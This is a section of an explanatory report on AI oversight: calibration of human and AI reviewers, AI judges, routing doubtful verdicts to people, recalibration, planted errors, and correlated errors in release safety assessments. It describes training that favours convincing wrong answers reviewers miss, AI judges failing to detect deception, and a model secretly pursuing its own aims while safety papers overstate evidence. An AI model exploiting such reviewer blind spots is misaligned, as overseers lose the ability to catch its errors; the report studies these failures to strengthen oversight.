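More labels do not help when reviewers keep making the same mistake. If reviewers accept a model's careful correct answers 60% of the time and its polished wrong answers 80% of the time, the wrong answers earn more reward, so training makes them more common. A confidence cut-off could make this worse, because reviewers who hesitate over the careful answers would send them for further checking, and the remaining labels would come mostly from polished answers.

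Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this kind of training concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, which is consistent with that argument.

### Whether an AI model's confidence is any better

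AI models can state a confidence too. If it fell as far as accuracy does on hard tasks, an organisation could use it in place of the reviewer's. Noam Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this with 11 models. (A different Michael led the debate experiment with human debaters.)

LifeEval is a task designed to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables, so luck in scoring cannot produce a hard-easy effect here.

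| Allowed error | True probability | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year (hardest) | 9.6% | 34.2% | +24.6 |
| 20 years (easiest) | 92.0% | 80.5% | −11.5 |

Between these two levels, the slope of confidence on accuracy is

b = (80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6) ≈ 0.56,

and a straight line through them changes from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%. The slope is steeper than the 0.37 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in untrained people, but their participants had a different task and a confidence scale that started at 50%.

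The average hides a large difference between reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and ordinary chat models. Noam Michael and colleagues report how much overconfidence rises with each point of difficulty. Subtracting that figure from 1 gives a rough estimate of b, because the models' guesses were close to the best possible ones.

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
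| --- | --- | --- |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Approximate slope b | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of almost exactly 0. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly depended on whether its answer had to be right to within one year or 20. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a slope of about 0.95. Reasoning may not be the cause of the difference, because the chat and reasoning models also differ in size and age, and one chat model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well as the typical reasoning model.

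LifeEval may make the models look better than they are, because each question states the allowed error and so shows how hard it is. A model judging a flawed proof gets no such indication of difficulty. Of the study's other tasks, the one closest to oversight asked models for the probability that a given answer was correct. About half the answers were made up. The probabilities were too high on average, so the models were too lenient, but this doesn't measure how overconfident they were in their verdicts.

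Results for newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had Brier scores of 0.103. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the newest.

Some of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The best models tended to give 25% confidence on these and were right more often than that, so they were underconfident on the hardest questions. This is the opposite of what the hard-easy effect predicts, probably because the lack of information was obvious, as it was for the people who had five minutes to read a long story.

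Some recent models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, or mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

The gap was much larger on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to forecast its chance on each. It settled nine of the 87 suitable conjectures (10.3%), while its mean forecast was 61.7%. Choosing problems by their forecasts probably inflated the gap, because the list would favour problems whose difficulty the model had underestimated. The model also made its forecasts before attempting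 the problems, so they do not measure how confident it would be in a finished proof.

Even so, the forecasts were useful for ranking, with a discrimination of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. Someone could use that ranking to decide where to spend computing time, but the high forecasts were not reliable at face value, since the model failed to settle six of the nine conjectures with forecasts of 80% or more.

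### AI models as judges

When an AI model reviews outputs, its confidence in its verdicts matters more than its confidence in its own answers. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. GPT-4o was right on 50% of the pairs, with an average gap of 39 points between confidence and accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64%, with a gap of 18 points, and DeepSeek-R1 on 77%, with a gap of 12. Most of the models were overconfident in their most confident verdicts. The study compares weak and strong judges on the same pairs, so the pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect more than the hard-easy effect.

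Li and colleagues come closer to a test of difficulty because they gave the same judges several kinds of material. Three AI judges tried to tell whether long answers contained made-up facts, without a source to check against. They agreed with human labels on only 54% to 56% of the answers, barely better than guessing, but their mean confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV's confidence on these answers also didn't indicate which of its verdicts were right, so no confidence cut-off could have reliably picked out the ones that needed further checking.

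Style caused a milder problem. Of the verdicts to which JEV gave at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the better of the two answers was more elaborately written, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse one was. Training a model to score well with such a judge could reward elaborate wrong answers.

Sending doubtful verdicts to a second model worked well on ordinary material. Li and colleagues set a 90% confidence cut-off in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs of answers. JEV sent 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6. Together, the two models were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every pair.

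### Sending an AI model's doubtful verdicts to people

The same method can combine AI and human reviewers. Let s be the share of outputs that an AI reviewer sends to people, A its own accuracy on those outputs and H the people's. Compared with using the AI alone, overall accuracy changes by

s(H − A).

The method therefore helps only if people do better than the AI on the outputs they receive. They can be worse everywhere else.

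Jain and colleagues used their AI fact-checker's confidence to decide which sentences to leave to human raters. They ran the fact-checker up to 50 times on each sentence and took the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The fact-checker rated 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the quotations the AI had found. The researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on a new batch.

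The cut-off still missed just over half of the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people judged. The other 125 or so had confidence above the cut-off, so their final ratings included no human judgment.

Across a wider range of tasks, Xu and colleagues found that their AI model alone was right 68.9% of the time and the best combination with people was right 69.3% of the time, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The methods could not use confidence to identify those questions, and the best ones used the AI's answer almost every time.

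Using the AI's confidence to decide which outputs get further checking failed completely on the three sets of questions about detecting deception, where the AI was as confident when wrong as when right. On one of them, Hidden Agenda, the human vote was slightly more accurate than the AI (83% to 82%), and the two made different kinds of mistakes. People could have contributed most on these deception questions, which are also the closest to what safety reviewers look for.

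### Ways to correct confidence

An organisation that knows its reviewers are overconfident can recalibrate their ratings. It gives them outputs with known answers, records how often they are right at each level of confidence, and replaces each stated confidence level with the observed accuracy. The reviewers don't have to change, and the method also works for AI judges.

The result of recalibration depends on which outputs are included. Suppose that when a reviewer says 90%, they are right 95% of the time on easy outputs and 65% of the time on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, recalibration turns 90% into 80%. The reviewer is now perfectly calibrated overall, but underconfident by 15 points on easy outputs and overconfident by 15 on hard ones. Recalibrating the two groups separately solves this, but still does not help find the wrong verdicts within a group, because it leaves the order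 of the ratings unchanged.

Correcting each group separately requires enough known answers in every group. Li and colleagues tried adjusting JEV's probabilities with a single number fitted to each test. This improved them on HaluEval but made them worse on new pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. Choosing a cut-off also requires enough known answers from each group. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, a 70% cut-off chosen from 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by almost five points. A more cautious rule, which used about 100 known answers for each new type of material, matched GPT-6's accuracy on two further tests but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6.

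The known answers also have to be right. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) recalibrates an AI judge group by group. It warns that this method may not protect groups missing from the data and that it inherits any flaws in the human labels. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that simple corrections worked best on measures where human raters were consistent. Safety measures were among those where AI judges differed most from people.

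Another approach is to ask reviewers why they might be wrong. Noam Michael and colleagues call this one of the most useful general remedies for human overconfidence, especially when people consider what information they lack. Koriat and colleagues had found something similar when people listed reasons for and against each answer. The exercise takes little effort, and it could raise the slope if people find more reasons for doubt on hard outputs. But reviewers can't list flaws they don't suspect, so if the most convincing errors raise no doubts, the exercise will lower confidence least on those errors, where lowering it matters most.

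Planting known errors among the outputs measures the rate of false acceptance directly. If reviewers accept 40 of 100 planted errors with a mean confidence of 88%, the organisation learns how often they miss such errors and how little their confidence helps to identify the missed ones. Reviewers who catch all 30 planted errors in a small trial could still be missing up to about 10% of errors of that kind. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version for AI research in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Planted errors represent real ones only if someone can think of the right kinds to plant. A model's own errors may be stranger than the planted ones, and training may already have removed the kinds that reviewers notice.

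Reviewers can also abstain. If a wrong verdict costs c and a further check costs k and always finds the truth, a reviewer with confidence q should abstain when

(1 − q) × c > k.

If a wrong verdict costs $200 and a further check costs $20, reviewers should abstain and request the check when their confidence is below 90%. A reviewer who reports 90% confidence on hard outputs but is right only 70% of the time will give a verdict instead, at an expected cost of $60, to save the $20 check. Letting reviewers abstain therefore helps only to the extent that their confidence is accurate. For the hardest outputs, there may also be no better judge to ask, and the organisation then has to decide whether to use an output that no one can judge.

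### From known answers to unknown ones

Recalibration and planted errors require cases where someone can say whether a verdict was right. Asking for reasons and allowing abstention do not, but an organisation needs such cases to find out whether either remedy works. The outputs that most need oversight include those that nobody can check, so the organisation has to assume that a correction fitted to checkable outputs also works for them.

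The invented overseer from the first section shows how fragile this is. Across their three easier levels, confidence falls by one point for every three points of accuracy, ending at 78% confidence and 65% accuracy. If their mean confidence is 74% on new outputs with no known answers, extending this line gives an estimated accuracy of 53%, close to the true 55% in that example. But if the new outputs contained flaws designed to look convincing, accuracy could be 40% at the same mean confidence, and no one could tell from the ratings.

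The hard-easy effect also becomes harder to correct for precisely as it gets stronger and the slope falls. When confidence moves by only one point for every three points of accuracy, each point of error in mean confidence moves the estimate of accuracy by three. If the overseer happened to be in a good mood and averaged 77% confidence instead of 74%, the estimate would rise from 53% to 62%.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training AI agents to do safety research. A developer can train an agent on tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing a good honesty test. But the developer cannot measure whether it does without being able to grade the harder task. They suggest studying this on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching, and on finished research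 whose results the model has not seen. Both would show how well a correction carries over across a known gap between tasks, but neither can test it on tasks that the best experts cannot check.

### Correlated errors in an overall safety assessment

Deciding whether to release a model usually requires combining many verdicts and research results into one estimate of risk. Agreement among these is weaker evidence if the people who produced them share blind spots, as is also true of expert reviewers.

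A standard formula converts n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models with different blind spots raised the equivalent number of independent judges, but the larger group's majority vote was no more accurate than that of the three leading models.

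*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how correlated errors can make unanimous verdicts seem more reliable than they are. Nine AI judges from seven model families each labeled how one sentence relates to another, and each was right about 68% of the time. If their errors were independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time, but they were right 90.9% of the time.

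Combining several reviewers' verdicts compounds their overconfidence. If three reviewers each accept an output with 90% confidence, each gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is correct, and multiplying these gives 729 to 1. If the output is hard to judge and each reviewer is right only 70% of the time, the combined odds are about 13 to 1, even if their errors are independent.

Bowkis and colleagues apply this to a plan in which AI agents research the safety of the next generation of agents. They imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. All ten may depend on the same theory of how such models behave. The agents that wrote them share training data and weights, and the human reviewers share biases. Each paper could be correct within its scope, with its uncertainty properly stated, and the overall assessment could still be far too confident.

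In an invented example, the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe. If ten such papers are treated as independent, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that their shared theory is wrong, and in that case all ten results would have been the same whether or not the model was safe, the probability is about 1 in 11. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that figure, but evidence that halved the chance of the theory being wrong would lower it to about 1 in 21.
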